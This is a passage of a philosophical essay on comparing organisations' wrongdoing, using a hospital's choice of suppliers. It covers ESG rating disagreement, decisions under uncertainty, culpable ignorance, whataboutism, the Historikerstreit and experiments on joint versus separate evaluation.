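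Some pairs will remain unranked even after this work, and the hospital should not treat them as ties. If A and B were tied, any small improvement in B would make it the better firm, but the same improvement might leave an unranked pair unranked. The hospital can choose between unranked firms on other grounds, such as price or which firm is more likely to reform under pressure.

The hospital has to be careful when it chooses suppliers repeatedly. Suppose it buys from B+ in the first year, switches to A in the second because neither is worse than the other, and switches to B in the third for the same reason. Each switch looks acceptable, but the hospital ends up with a worse supplier than it started with. It can avoid this by comparing each new supplier with those it has already left, as well as with its current one.

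The publisher of such a comparison can also let readers set the disputed weight themselves. It could list D as the worst firm and say that B is worse than A only if a point of labour harm counts for more than 1.4 points of weapons involvement. A pacifist and a trade unionist could both use that list, even if they bought gloves from different firms.

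## How much must one know before ranking?

The hospital could compare Firms A, B, D and E because it had scores for them, but somebody has to find and check the facts behind such scores. This work is the epistemic burden of ranking. Some facts are hidden, since a factory that mistreats its workers rarely discloses it. Others are disputed, as when a manager and a union give different accounts of the same dormitory. A three-year-old inspection report may also be out of date because the factory has since changed owners.

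The amount one must know grows with the number of organisations and the number of things each can do wrong. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) uses 64 categories to sort what six commercial agencies measure about companies, from water use to child labour. A fund that owns shares in 7,000 companies, like Norway's, would need 448,000 judgements to cover every category for each company, which would take one person more than 260 years at an hour per judgement.

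Investors therefore buy ratings from specialist agencies. These are usually called ESG ratings, because they cover environmental, social and governance conduct.

### How often do professional raters agree?

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared how KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI rated the same 924 companies in 2014. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will default, correlate at 0.99.

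For someone choosing between two suppliers, it helps to convert these figures into the chance that two raters put a pair of firms in the same order. If the scores follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, that chance is:

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

This gives about 68 per cent for a correlation of 0.54 and 95 per cent for 0.99, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. So a hospital that asks a second ESG rater which of two randomly chosen firms is better should expect it to disagree with the first about one time in three, though less often if the firms' scores are far apart.

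To find out why the agencies disagree, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into the 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They could then split the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the raters cover different things | Only one of them considers lobbying | 38% |
| Measurement: they measure the same thing differently | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, the other by court cases | 56% |
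| Weight: they attach different importance to the same thing | One counts labour practices for more than lobbying | 6% |

The shares depend partly on the method. An alternative calculation made scope as important as measurement, but weight still played a minor role.

The dispute over how to weigh labour harm against weapons can still matter. The agencies spread their weights over dozens of categories, where differences can partly cancel out, but a hospital comparing two faults has no other categories to offset a difference in weights. The result does show that even when people agree on the weights, most of their disagreement may remain, because they have different ideas of what happened.

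The agencies sometimes disagree widely about facts. Their scores for whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board correlated at only 0.59, even though anyone can look this up. On indigenous rights, the scores from Sustainalytics and Refinitiv were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others. This effect explained about 15 per cent of the variation in category scores after they controlled for company and category. It may arise because analysts specialise in companies, so a good general impression of a company affects all its scores, or because some agencies refuse a good score to any company that leaves a question blank, whatever its conduct. Either way, ten good scores from one agency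 are weaker evidence than ten independent reports.

### What a rating compares, and when

Newer research suggests that raters also disagree because they compare companies with different rivals. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, studied 1,742 firms that four agencies rated between 2013 and 2019. Most agencies score a company relative to others in its industry, but they define industries differently. Refinitiv put British American Tobacco in food and beverages. MSCI and S&P both put it in tobacco, but in 2014 MSCI's tobacco group had 36 companies and S&P's had nine.

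Kim and colleagues found that much of the disagreement between raters remains when scores are averaged across a whole industry, which suggests that random errors about individual firms don't fully explain it. On a scale where 0 is the average company and 1 is a standard deviation above it, MSCI gave metal mining firms an average of −1.14 in 2014 and S&P gave them +0.12. The two agencies were much closer on securities firms, at −0.16 and −0.29, although mining firms publish more standardised environmental data. In a simulation using two raters' data, differences in industries and peer groups accounted for about 30 per cent of industry-level disagreement when the raters measured nearly the same thing.

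A tobacco company with an excellent score may only be better than other tobacco companies. A buyer looking for the least bad organisation can't meaningfully compare that score with a furniture maker's mediocre one, because each company is scored against others in its own industry.

The choice of rater can also change what researchers conclude about wrongdoing in general. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) measured greenwashing at 200 large European firms in 2023 as the gap between how well a firm reports on the climate and how much it emits for its size. It scored the reporting twice, once with a climate score from the disclosure organisation CDP and once with an environmental score from the data company LSEG. The two measures of greenwashing correlated at only 0.54. Firms in a leading share index had a gap 0.78 points wider than other firms with CDP's scores,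 but only 0.02 points wider with LSEG's, which is indistinguishable from zero. Firms that used more renewable energy had a smaller gap on both measures. A buyer can run the same test by changing the rater and checking which conclusions still hold.

*Understanding the Dispersion of Environmental Scores across Industrial Sectors* (Peña, Desender and Guo, 2026) reports that rating agencies disagree more about high-emission industries, where a buyer most needs guidance. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one of the three "ratings" measures how much managers and analysts talk about climate change in conference calls, which is unlikely to match a rating of what companies do.

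Ratings can also lag behind the facts. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes a study in which Florian Berg and three co-authors reconstructed the scores that MSCI's published rules would have produced between 2014 and 2022. The actual scores clustered just short of the thresholds for a new letter grade, but the raw scores did not cluster there before MSCI's review committees saw them. The researchers therefore concluded that the committees were holding ratings steady, perhaps to spare investors the cost of reshuffling their portfolios.

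MSCI (2026) rejects this, arguing that the researchers could not reproduce its scores accurately and overlooked a 2020 change of method. It also points to a smooth distribution of scores in April 2026, but that is weak evidence about 2014 to 2022, and MSCI adds that it corrected historical patterns "where" they occurred. The objection about reproducing the scores is more serious, because the whole finding depends on the reconstruction. Both sides also cite how often ratings change, but their figures are nearly the same. The researchers found a new letter grade in 24.3 per cent of the yearly company records that committees reassessed, and MSCI says at least 25 per cent of its ratings change each year.

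A rating can also change without any change in the company. According to Aberdeen Investments' *Judgement matters when ESG ratings clash*, MSCI's update of its method in March 2026 changed the ratings of about a third of the companies it covers.

Even an accurate and current rating may measure something other than what the hospital wants to know. MSCI says its ratings are meant to measure a company's resilience to environmental, social and governance risks that matter financially. A firm that abuses workers who can't sue, in a country whose newspapers don't report it, may face little financial risk from the abuse, even though the workers are harmed just as much.

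### Why known wrongs are a biased sample

If a buyer who distrusts ratings counts documented wrongs instead, the result depends on both how many wrongs each organisation commits and how many of them come out. Suppose a factory with an active union has 20 serious abuses in a year and outsiders learn of 12. Another factory keeps visitors away and has 50 abuses, of which outsiders learn of 5. The second factory is worse but has fewer abuses on record. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki similarly complain that research that identifies greenwashing by its scandals misses the firms nobody has caught.

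Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about firms that disclosed more, contrary to the conventional view that disclosure reduces disagreement. They compared how much firms in 69 countries disclosed between 2004 and 2016 with how far MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics disagreed about them. Disagreement also rose when a country or stock exchange made disclosure compulsory, which makes it less likely that the result arose because firms with complicated records chose to publish more.

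Christensen and colleagues attribute this to interpretation. If a firm publishes its injury rate, each rater has to decide, without a shared standard, whether the rate is good or bad. Raters disagree less about inputs, such as whether a firm has a diversity policy, than about outcomes, such as what share of its staff are women. This is a problem for a ranking by seriousness, which depends on outcomes. A rater who wants to look reliable can concentrate on policies, but will then reward firms for writing them.

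Raters also disagree when a firm discloses little. Kim and colleagues found more industry-level disagreement about private firms than about public ones, and suggest that raters who lack information about a firm fall back on their differing views of its industry. The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the disagreement. Raters may disagree about what a firm's disclosures mean and, when it discloses little, about what its industry is like.

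Campaigners add a further bias. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) used data on corporate boycotts to test whether a virtuous image protects a company. A review in Jotwell describes the two hypotheses. A good reputation might lead activists to forgive the occasional lapse, or it might make a company more of a target by raising expectations and attracting attention. The results supported the second. Companies with better reputations were more likely to face a boycott, as were those that had announced more socially responsible activities in the preceding six months.

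King and McDonnell suggest that misconduct stands out more against a virtuous image, and that activists choose well-known targets to publicise their causes. Sharon Gilad, who wrote the review, suggests that announcements of good deeds may instead be a poor guide to conduct, in which case the activists may be seeing through the publicity. Although the study therefore doesn't show that boycotts fall on the better companies, it does show that the number of campaigns against a company is a poor measure of how badly it behaves, since an obscure firm with the same faults would attract fewer.

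A buyer can correct for some of this by asking how hard anyone has looked. Five findings from one brief visit may be a worse sign than twelve from a year of weekly inspections. The hospital can also ask every supplier the same questions and choose which factories to inspect at random, so that the source of the evidence no longer depends on a supplier's fame or openness.

### Denazification as a test at scale

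After 1945 the American occupation authorities in Germany tried to grade a whole population by each person's part in Nazism. They were judging individuals rather than organisations, but like a buyer they had too many cases and too little reliable evidence.

They began with a questionnaire, the *Fragebogen*, whose 131 questions covered jobs, income, military service and membership of Nazi organisations. In March 1946 a new law gave the work to German tribunals staffed largely by laypeople. Every adult in the zone had to complete a shorter registration form. The tribunals had to place people in one of five classes, with penalties that ran from years in a labour camp for major offenders to a fine for followers. The law presumed that holders of certain offices belonged in the more serious classes unless they proved otherwise.

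About 13 million people registered, and more than 3.5 million of them could be charged under the law. Amnesties, mainly for the young and the poor, removed most of these cases. The tribunals decided roughly 950,000 cases and closed about a third of those without assigning a class. Historians usually give the following totals for the rest, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Class | People | Share of those classified |
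|---|---|---|
| Major offenders | 1,700 | 0.3% |
| Offenders | 22,100 | 3.5% |
| Lesser offenders | 106,400 | 16.8% |
| Followers | 485,100 | 76.5% |
| Exonerated | 18,500 | 2.9% |

The Nazi Party had millions of members, and most of them may really have been followers, so these figures don't prove that the tribunals were too lenient. The way the tribunals reached their decisions is better evidence. Accused people collected testimonials from neighbours, colleagues and priests, and few tribunals had time to check them. Germans nicknamed these testimonials *Persilscheine*, after a washing powder. Many tribunals also took the simple cases first, because serious ones needed more preparation.

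There was still a backlog of serious cases when the Cold War set in and the American authorities wanted to finish quickly. Amendments in 1947 and 1948 let prosecutors charge many suspected offenders as mere followers, so some people with serious records got off more lightly than minor party members whom the tribunals had dealt with earlier. The political scientist John Herz called the programme a fiasco in 1948. The historian Lutz Niethammer titled his study of the programme in Bavaria *Die Mitläuferfabrik* ("the follower factory").

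If a person's class depended on the date of their hearing, the classes were unreliable even as a rough ranking. More staff would have helped, and so would hearing the cases in a different order. An organisation with more suppliers than it can investigate should start with those most likely to have done something grave, and should set its standards before a backlog gives it a reason to relax them.

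### Choosing without all the facts

Most buyers will have to choose before they know everything. A case that the philosopher Frank Jackson described in 1991 shows why it is a mistake to always pick the option least likely to involve doing wrong.

A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor but troublesome skin complaint. Drug A will almost certainly relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe drug A.

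If any treatment short of the best available is wrong, drug A is sure to be wrong, since one of the others would cure the patient, while B and C each have an even chance of being right. A doctor who minimised her chance of acting wrongly would therefore choose B or C, with an even chance of killing the patient. Suppose instead that she minimises expected seriousness, which is the seriousness of each possible wrong multiplied by its probability, then added up. If leaving the complaint half-treated has a seriousness of 1 and killing the patient has a seriousness of 1,000, the expected seriousness is 1 for drug A and 500 for each of the others, so she would choose drug A, which is the right answer.

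Michael Zimmerman and others would reply that prescribing drug A isn't wrong at all, because what a doctor ought to do depends on the evidence she has. Even on that view, to discover that A is the permissible choice she has to compare how likely the possible results are and how bad they would be, because knowing only which drug is probably best would mislead her.

The same goes for suppliers. A firm that certainly underpays a few hours of overtime can be a better choice than one that probably does nothing wrong but has a one in ten chance of using forced labour. The suppliers commit these wrongs, and the hospital at most contributes to them. But if the hospital would contribute about the same proportion of any supplier's wrongs, choosing the supplier whose wrongs have the lowest expected seriousness also minimises the hospital's own contribution.

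### What is it worth to find out about Firm C?

Firm C publishes nothing. Suppose it has no involvement in weapons, and inspections of similar factories suggest a 70 per cent chance that its labour harm scores 2 and a 30 per cent chance that it scores 9. The hospital gives labour harm a weight of 0.6. Firm A's total is then 3.4 and Firm B's is 3.6, while Firm C's is either 1.2 (0.6 × 2) or 5.4 (0.6 × 9).

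Firm C's expected total = 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 5.4 = 2.46

So the hospital should prefer Firm C, although C might turn out worse than either A or B. A more cautious buyer could compare worst cases and choose A, whose 3.4 is better than C's possible 5.4. But a buyer who considered only worst cases would reject C even if the chance of grave abuse were one in a thousand. A buyer who especially wants to avoid grave wrongs can give them higher scores and still take the probabilities into account.

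An audit that revealed the truth would let the hospital buy from C if the firm was good and switch to A if it wasn't.

Expected total with the audit = 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 3.4 = 1.86

The audit lowers the expected total from 2.46 to 1.86, so it is worth up to 0.6 units of seriousness. To compare this with the auditor's fee, the hospital must decide how much it would pay to make its supplier one unit less bad. Real audits are sometimes wrong, and an audit's value falls quickly as its error rate rises.

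| Audit of Firm C | Expected total | Worth up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.46 | – |
| Always reveals the truth | 1.86 | 0.60 |
| Catches 80% of bad firms, wrongly flags 10% of good ones | 2.13 | 0.33 |
| Catches 30% of bad firms, wrongly flags 10% of good ones | 2.43 | 0.03 |

The weakest audit is nearly worthless because it rarely gives the hospital a good reason to change its mind. A buyer can likewise stop investigating when more information is unlikely to change the decision. Firm D is worse than A and B on both counts, so spending a month finding out whether its weapons score should be 8 or 7 would not change the buyer's choice.

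The figures so far leave out Firm C's silence, which is evidence. Suppose 80 per cent of bad firms publish nothing, compared with 30 per cent of good ones. The odds that C is bad were 3 to 7. Multiplying them by 80/30 gives 8 to 7, or a probability of about 53 per cent, and C's expected total rises to 3.44. Firm A is now a very slightly better choice, at 3.4.

A firm's silence changes the hospital's choice here only if bad firms are more than about 2.6 times as likely as good ones to keep quiet. Silence also makes the perfect audit more valuable. The hospital's best option now scores 3.4 without the audit, and its expected score with the audit is 2.37, so the audit is worth 1.03 units instead of 0.6. An audit is more valuable when the choice is closer and the firms could differ more.

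How much we can infer from a firm's silence depends on why it is silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if firms can prove their quality at no cost, the best ones will do so, then the next best, until buyers can assume the worst of any that still say nothing. This reasoning fails when proof is expensive, as it may be for a small glove factory. It also fails if publicity can make a firm a target, as King and McDonnell's results suggest, because a decent firm might then keep quiet about its good conduct. If nearly all small glove makers publish nothing, we can infer very little from Firm C's silence.

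The hospital can learn more from a firm's failure to disclose information by offering to pay for an inspection. A firm that has never published a report may just lack the staff to write one, but there are fewer innocent explanations for turning away an inspector whose fee the hospital has offered to pay.

### When is ignorance an excuse?

Suppose the hospital buys from Firm C without checking, and C turns out to be holding its workers captive. The purchasing officer can truthfully say that nobody knew, but whether that is an excuse depends on why nobody knew.

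Holly Smith examined such cases in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In her main example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. The doctor didn't know of the danger, but should have learned of it by reading a recent medical journal. Smith calls the failure to read the journal a "benighting act", because it leaves the doctor ignorant when making the later decision. She asks whether the doctor is to blame for the blindness as well, or only for not reading the journal.

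For a buyer, the difference matters when luck affects the outcome. Suppose two hospitals skip the same cheap audit out of the same carelessness, and one's supplier turns out to be decent while the other's uses slave labour. If blame attaches only to the benighting act, here skipping the audit, the hospitals are equally blameworthy, and anyone who condemns only the second is judging its luck. If blame extends to what follows, the second hospital is more blameworthy. On either view, the first hospital can't take credit for having chosen well.

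The value of the audit gives a rough test of which failures to investigate are benighting acts. If a reliable audit of Firm C was worth far more than its cost and the hospital skipped it, the hospital's ignorance is a poor excuse. If the audit would have cost more than it was worth, the hospital did nothing wrong by skipping it, even if the result was bad. Lepora and Goodin count culpable ignorance as knowledge when they assess complicity, so the test also helps decide whether a buyer can be an accomplice to something it didn't know about.

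In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), Gideon Rosen argues that this kind of blame is much harder to establish than it looks. He holds that people are to blame for acting from ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance. If they failed to check because they didn't realise they should, the same question arises about that failure, and so on back to somebody who knowingly did wrong, if there is such a person. A purchasing officer who was never told to ask about labour conditions may have a complete excuse.

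That is a serious argument for judging the officer leniently. It does less to excuse the hospital, whose board designs its purchasing procedures and can learn from other hospitals' mistakes. Even if nobody deserves blame for the first purchase, the excuse no longer holds once a newspaper or a union has told the board what to look for.

### Relying on raters, and suspending judgement

Nobody can check everything, so relying on other people's research is often responsible. A small charity that chooses a bank by a published rating has checked enough if the rating measures the conduct the charity cares about and comes from people who had reason to get it right. The charity should look at the scores for particular kinds of conduct as well as the headline figure, and find out who owns the rater. HKU Business School's *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* describes research on one agency that gave higher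 scores to "sister firms", companies that shared its owners. This pattern is consistent with a conflict of interest.

Disagreement between raters is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't by itself show that either is bad. Azarmsa and Shapiro, in *The Market for ESG Ratings*, use an economic model to argue that two agencies give investors more information if each specialises. If one studied dormitories and the other pollution, for example, their overall ratings might often conflict, and forcing them to use the same method would remove the conflict by throwing away information. This explains differences of scope much better than differences of measurement, which made up the larger share of the disagreement in Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's main analysis. If two agencies inspect the same dormitory and reach opposite conclusions, at least one has probably missed something.

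Averaging the two ratings makes sense when they differ because of random error, but when the raters have studied different things, a buyer is better off keeping their findings separate and weighing them.

Sometimes the evidence is too thin to support a ranking, but a rough estimate can be enough. If the hospital can say only that Firm C's chance of being bad is between 10 and 40 per cent, it can still prefer C to A, because C remains the better choice until that chance passes about 52 per cent. If the range is 30 to 70 per cent, the hospital should suspend judgement on which of the two is worse, since any figure it picked to settle the question would be a guess.

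If stocks are low, the hospital can buy from A on a short contract while it goes on asking questions about C. If stocks will last for months and an inspection report is due in weeks, it should wait. A public accusation needs stronger evidence than a decision to buy elsewhere, because a false accusation can ruin an innocent firm. A 53 per cent chance that Firm C is abusing its workers may justify giving the order to A, but it doesn't justify telling other hospitals that C is an abuser.

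## Does comparing wrongs excuse them?

If a journalist asks Firm B's managers about the passports, they can reply that Firm D has a worse record on both labour and weapons, and cite the hospital's scores as proof. Every organisation in a ranking except the worst can reply this way. If this were a good defence, comparing organisations by the seriousness of their wrongs would help most of them avoid blame.

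"Whataboutism" is the common name for answering a charge of wrongdoing by pointing to someone else's. Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, quotes a 1974 letter to the *Irish Times* in which Sean O'Conaill complained about "the Whatabouts". When anyone condemned the violence of the Provisional IRA, these people asked about internment or Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot dead fourteen civil rights marchers. Soviet propagandists answered criticism of their human rights record the same way.

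Bowell accepts that British actions were relevant to the wider conflict, and anyone negotiating a peace had to know about them. But those actions were no defence to the charge against the IRA, because a massacre by soldiers in one city doesn't make it permissible to bomb a pub in another.

### When is "what about them?" a fair question?

In the television drama *The Good Wife*, a wedding planner refuses to work for a gay couple on religious grounds. A lawyer gets her to admit that Jesus condemned divorce but never homosexuality, and that in the past year she has planned two weddings for people who had been married before. *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency* (Barceló Aspeitia, 2020) argues that the lawyer is doing more than accusing her of inconsistency. The planner could fix the inconsistency by promising to turn away divorced people too, but the lawyer would still suspect that religion was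 not her real reason.

On this account, the question is fair if the suspicion is justified, and justifying a suspicion takes less evidence than justifying a belief. Without good grounds for suspicion, the question is a distraction, and Barceló Aspeitia uses "whataboutism" only for such cases.

Suppose the hospital drops Firm B, saying it never deals with firms that have held workers' passports, but keeps a laundry contractor that did the same. Firm B can fairly ask why the hospital kept the laundry contractor. Asking may expose the hospital's real motive, perhaps that the purchasing officer wants to help a brother-in-law at a rival glove maker, but it doesn't excuse Firm B for holding its own workers' passports.

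"What about them?" can also be a fair way to ask whether someone has considered all the relevant evidence. *What About Whataboutism?* (Casey and Aikin, 2024) starts from the idea that a reason for doing something is a reason for doing it rather than something else. Carrying Tiny Tim out of a burning building sounds admirable until someone asks about Tiny Tom, who was next to him and just as easy to carry out. Similarly, if a consultant recommends Firm B because it admits auditors, the hospital should ask about other firms that admit auditors and never held any passports.

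Such questions can also overwhelm a good case. In another of Casey and Aikin's examples, Tamir suggests buying a dishwasher, and Ronda reasonably asks about the price, the heat and the installation. But if she then asks about the noise, the water, the electricity bill, the residue on the glasses and the lost pleasure of drying dishes together, his case seems to weaken with each question, even if none of them matters much. A company under investigation can make the case against it seem weaker in the same way, by asking about forty competitors.

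Unequal treatment is sometimes a good reason to object, as Bowell shows with one dispute at home and another at work. Billy's father tells him to tidy his room, and Billy points out that his brother Bobby's room is just as messy. He may be right that his father is unfair, but the room still needs tidying. Taylor's manager asks Taylor to work at the weekend but lets Rowan off to play in a hockey final. Here the unfairness seems to be a reason to refuse, unless Rowan gave up an earlier weekend. Firm B is in Billy's position. If a regulator fined Firm B and ignored six other firms that had done the same, the firm could complain about the regulator, but its workers could still complain about the firm.

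Some people argue that if nobody acted against an earlier wrong, nobody should act against this one. In Justice Everywhere's *‘Whataboutism’ about justice*, the political theorist Alexandru Volacu discusses the argument that a country should not help Ukrainian refugees because it had neglected Syrian ones. Refusing both groups would be consistent, but it would add a second injustice to the first. Similarly, a hospital that discovers it has been using a bad laundry has a reason to review the laundry's contract, but no reason to accept bad glove makers as well. Consistency does matter in its own right when the unequal treatment is the injustice, for example if a state helps ethnic Ukrainians but turns away Romani people from Ukraine.

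Whether a comparison is a good argument also depends on what the person making it wants people to do. When President Trump proposed to ban certain flavours of vape pods, a radio listener asked, "What about guns?" If the listener meant that Trump should leave vaping alone, the argument was poor, because a government can deal with both. Bowell contrasts this with a March 2020 article in which the journalist Owen Jones asked why governments didn't treat the climate crisis as urgently as coronavirus. Jones wanted more action on the climate and no less on the virus. Similarly, a manager who brings up Firm D's record makes a useful point if the aim is to get Firm D inspected, but not if it is to keep inspectors out of Firm B.

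### What a comparison can change

Comparing two organisations can help someone choose between them, but it doesn't excuse the wrong either has done. In the hospital's table, Firm B scored 6 for labour harm. When the hospital found out that Firm D scored 7, Firm B moved from worst to second worst, but its score stayed at 6 because nothing about the passports had changed. *Comparing Wrongs* (Simon, 2016) gives the example of ambulance crews, who treat the most critically injured people first even though someone with a broken arm also needs treatment.

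Casey and Aikin make a related point about an exchange between two speakers. Analisa condemns a country's treatment of gay and transgender people, and Barron replies by asking about killings abroad by the United States. Barron treats her remark as a claim about which country is worse. But nobody can rank wrongs without first looking at each of them, and Analisa was looking at one.

Other organisations' conduct can affect how much blame a firm deserves, because it is evidence of what the firm could have done. If every factory in a district holds passports because the police demand it, Firm B's managers may have a partial excuse. The comparison makes them look worse if most factories of the same size operate without holding any. But finding a firm that did something worse does not by itself excuse them.

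Firm B might also argue that returning the passports would have forced it to close. This argument compares what Firm B did with what else it could have done. Those alternatives can affect how serious the wrong was, as they do on the gap view. But if the argument is sound, it would still be sound if Firm D didn't exist.

The rule is hard to follow. Arendt warned that people forget they chose an evil, and the same can happen with rankings, where "the least bad supplier" easily becomes "a good supplier" in next year's report. A hospital can reduce this risk by always publishing the finding against a firm next to its rank.

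### False equivalence

People who use whataboutism often draw a false equivalence, treating two wrongs as equal because they share some feature, even though they differ in what made the first one wrong. For example, Firm B, which took away 400 people's power to leave, might say that a rival has "also had passport problems" when the rival's office lost one passport and replaced it within a week. The fallacy of gray is the same mistake applied to everyone.

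Bowell gives the example of a university vice-chancellor defending a restructuring plan. The vice-chancellor admitted there was room for improvement, then challenged all workplaces, including the newspaper covering the story, to look at their own culture. This modest-sounding reply implies that the university is no worse than other workplaces, but gives no evidence about any of them.

A false equivalence can also arise from an effort to be fair. Casey and Aikin use the term "bothsiderism" for the inference that, just because a disagreement continues, nobody can settle it or the truth lies halfway between the sides. A company benefits from this inference when it disputes every finding against it, however weak its objections.

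One can test a claimed equivalence by stating why the first act was wrong and checking how far that reason applies to the second. Bowell applies this test to the complaint that white men have no special scholarships when an underserved group does. Such scholarships exist because of a history of exclusion, which Bowell argues the dominant group does not share. Someone who still objects has to dispute that history or its relevance.

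The charge of false equivalence can be mistaken too. An inspector who says that Firm B and a chemical company both hid records has compared them in one respect without calling them equally bad. The firm with the worse record has an obvious motive for confusing the two claims, but so does the other firm, which may not want to be mentioned alongside it.

### The dispute over comparing atrocities

The best-known argument about whether comparison excuses wrongs began in West Germany in 1986. On 6 June the historian Ernst Nolte published an article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* asking whether the link between the Gulag, the Soviet system of prison camps, and Auschwitz was more than chronological. He suggested that the Bolsheviks' murder of whole classes was the precursor of the Nazis' murder of a whole race, and that the Nazis may have acted as they did because they saw themselves as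 potential victims of the Bolsheviks. In July the philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied in *Die Zeit*, accusing Nolte and several other historians of apologetics. He thought presenting Nazi crimes as a response to a Soviet threat made them seem less singular and helped Germans feel comfortable with their past.

Nolte had written in the same article that one mass murder can't justify another, but his critics had good reason not to be reassured, because he did more than compare the two regimes. Both did murder millions of people. But he also suggested that one regime's murders led to the other's, which is a causal claim that needs its own evidence. He also presented the murderers as frightened people reacting to a threat, which encourages readers to blame them less. Habermas's objection is strongest against this portrayal, and someone who accepts the objection can still compare the two regimes.

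Nolte's critics made comparisons too. The historian Eberhard Jäckel argued that the murder of the Jews was unique because no state had ever before decided to kill every member of a group, including old people and babies, and used all its power to do so. Nobody could know this without looking at what other states had done. Helmut Dubiel and Gabriel Motzkin edited a collection of fourteen essays on comparing Nazism and Communism called *The Lesser Evil*, the same title as Margalit's chapter. According to its description, comparison is the only way to show that a movement is uniquely evil, and if people remember the two evils in isolation, the memories will compete for importance and distort what happened.

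In one of these essays, "Comparative Evil", the philosopher Berel Lang defends comparison more generally. Lang thinks that practically everyone accepts that some wrongs are worse than others, and that the history of how people have judged each other shows this better than any theory does. Deciding which of two particular wrongs is worse is harder, because it requires counting victims or distinguishing degrees of intention, and the result may be imprecise or inconclusive. Lang replies that this is mostly a problem for people who ask for too much precision, and he applies Aristotle's advice to expect only as much precision as the subject allows. On this view, comparison is central to moral judgement, since there is no right without wrong.

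The point about precision is convincing, because a ranking doesn't need exact measurements. The claim about right and wrong shows less. Calling an act wrong requires contrasting it with acts that are not wrong, but it doesn't require ranking it against another wrong. A court can convict a murderer without deciding whether another murderer was worse. Lang is more convincing in arguing that people can't decide how serious a wrong is, or how severely to punish it, without some idea of how other wrongs compare.

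Habermas's worry is still a good reason to look at who is making a comparison and why. A historian of the Soviet Union who compares the two camp systems will probably help people understand both. When the descendants of the perpetrators bring up another country's camps each time someone mentions their own, their facts may be just as accurate, but the comparison keeps the conversation away from what happened in their own country.

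### Judging one at a time and side by side

People can rank two options differently when they see them together than when they see them separately. In a 1996 study by Christopher Hsee, people who saw only one of two music dictionaries offered more for a nearly new one with 10,000 entries than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. A torn cover looks bad by itself, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000.

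Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, used this method to study companies that do harm through someone else. They were thinking of the drug company Merck, which sold two cancer drugs to a smaller firm that then raised the price, taking some patients' monthly costs from $160 to $1,100. In their first three experiments, with 150, 165 and 69 participants, a company either did some harm itself or sold the business to another company that did more harm. Some participants rated one version from 1 (not at all unethical) to 10 (very unethical). Others saw both and rated which was worse, from −5 to 5, with positive numbers meaning that selling was worse.

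| What happened (direct harm / harm after a sale) | Direct, seen alone | Sale, seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $3 pill rises to $9 / to $15 | 6.85 | 5.05 | 0.94 |
| A developer cleans up 40% of toxic land / none of it | 7.09 | 5.80 | 1.17 |
| Pollution rises by 25% / by 75% | 6.92 | 5.21 | 2.81 |

People who saw only one version were easier on the company that sold the business, although the sale led to a worse result. People who saw both versions judged the sale more harshly. This doesn't prove that the second group was right, because the pill prices are easy to compare, and people may have given them too much weight and forgotten that the other company chose the higher price.

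Another pair of experiments deals with this problem by keeping the price at $9 in every version. In one, 518 people in Kentucky each rated a single version, and in the other, 43 people in Massachusetts rated all four. The groups differed in other ways too, so it is better to compare the pattern within each column than the numbers across a row.

| What the company did | Seen alone | Seen together |
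|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a firm that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold it knowing that the firm would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid another firm to sell it at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who saw one version judged the company somewhat less harshly for acting through another firm, even when it knew what would happen or was in full control. People who saw all four did so only when its knowledge and control were unclear. This is good evidence that comparison can correct people's judgements, because it removed only the leniency that had no good basis. With only 43 people, the experiment could have missed a small remaining difference. Even so, a hospital that buys Firm B's gloves through a wholesaler should compare this with buying them directly before deciding that the wholesaler makes it less complicit.

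Comparison also corrects some judgements about mixed motives. Daniel Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million for charities in nine years. It collapsed after the public learned that it was a business and that he earned nearly $400,000 a year. Donations from one annual event it had run fell from $71 million to $11 million. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) tested whether people judge good deeds done for gain more harshly than selfish acts that do no good.

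In their first experiment, 162 adults read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. People who read only one version of the story rated his morality, on a scale from 1 to 9, at 4.75 if she worked at a homeless shelter and 5.62 if she worked at a coffee shop. Those who read both versions gave him 5.11 and 5.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also recognised that helping the shelter did more good, which people who read one version had not clearly recognised. So when people compared the two, they no longer judged him more harshly for helping homeless people.

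Seeing options together doesn't always have this effect. In a second experiment, people imagined running a charity and chose between two fundraisers, one of whom raised more money but also earned more. They saw the figures side by side, and on average they passed up about $173,000 for the charity to avoid hiring the better-paid fundraiser. People who imagined raising money for a corporation passed up only about $59,000. The comparison showed what the charity would lose, but it also drew attention to the fundraiser's pay.

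### Who chooses the comparison?

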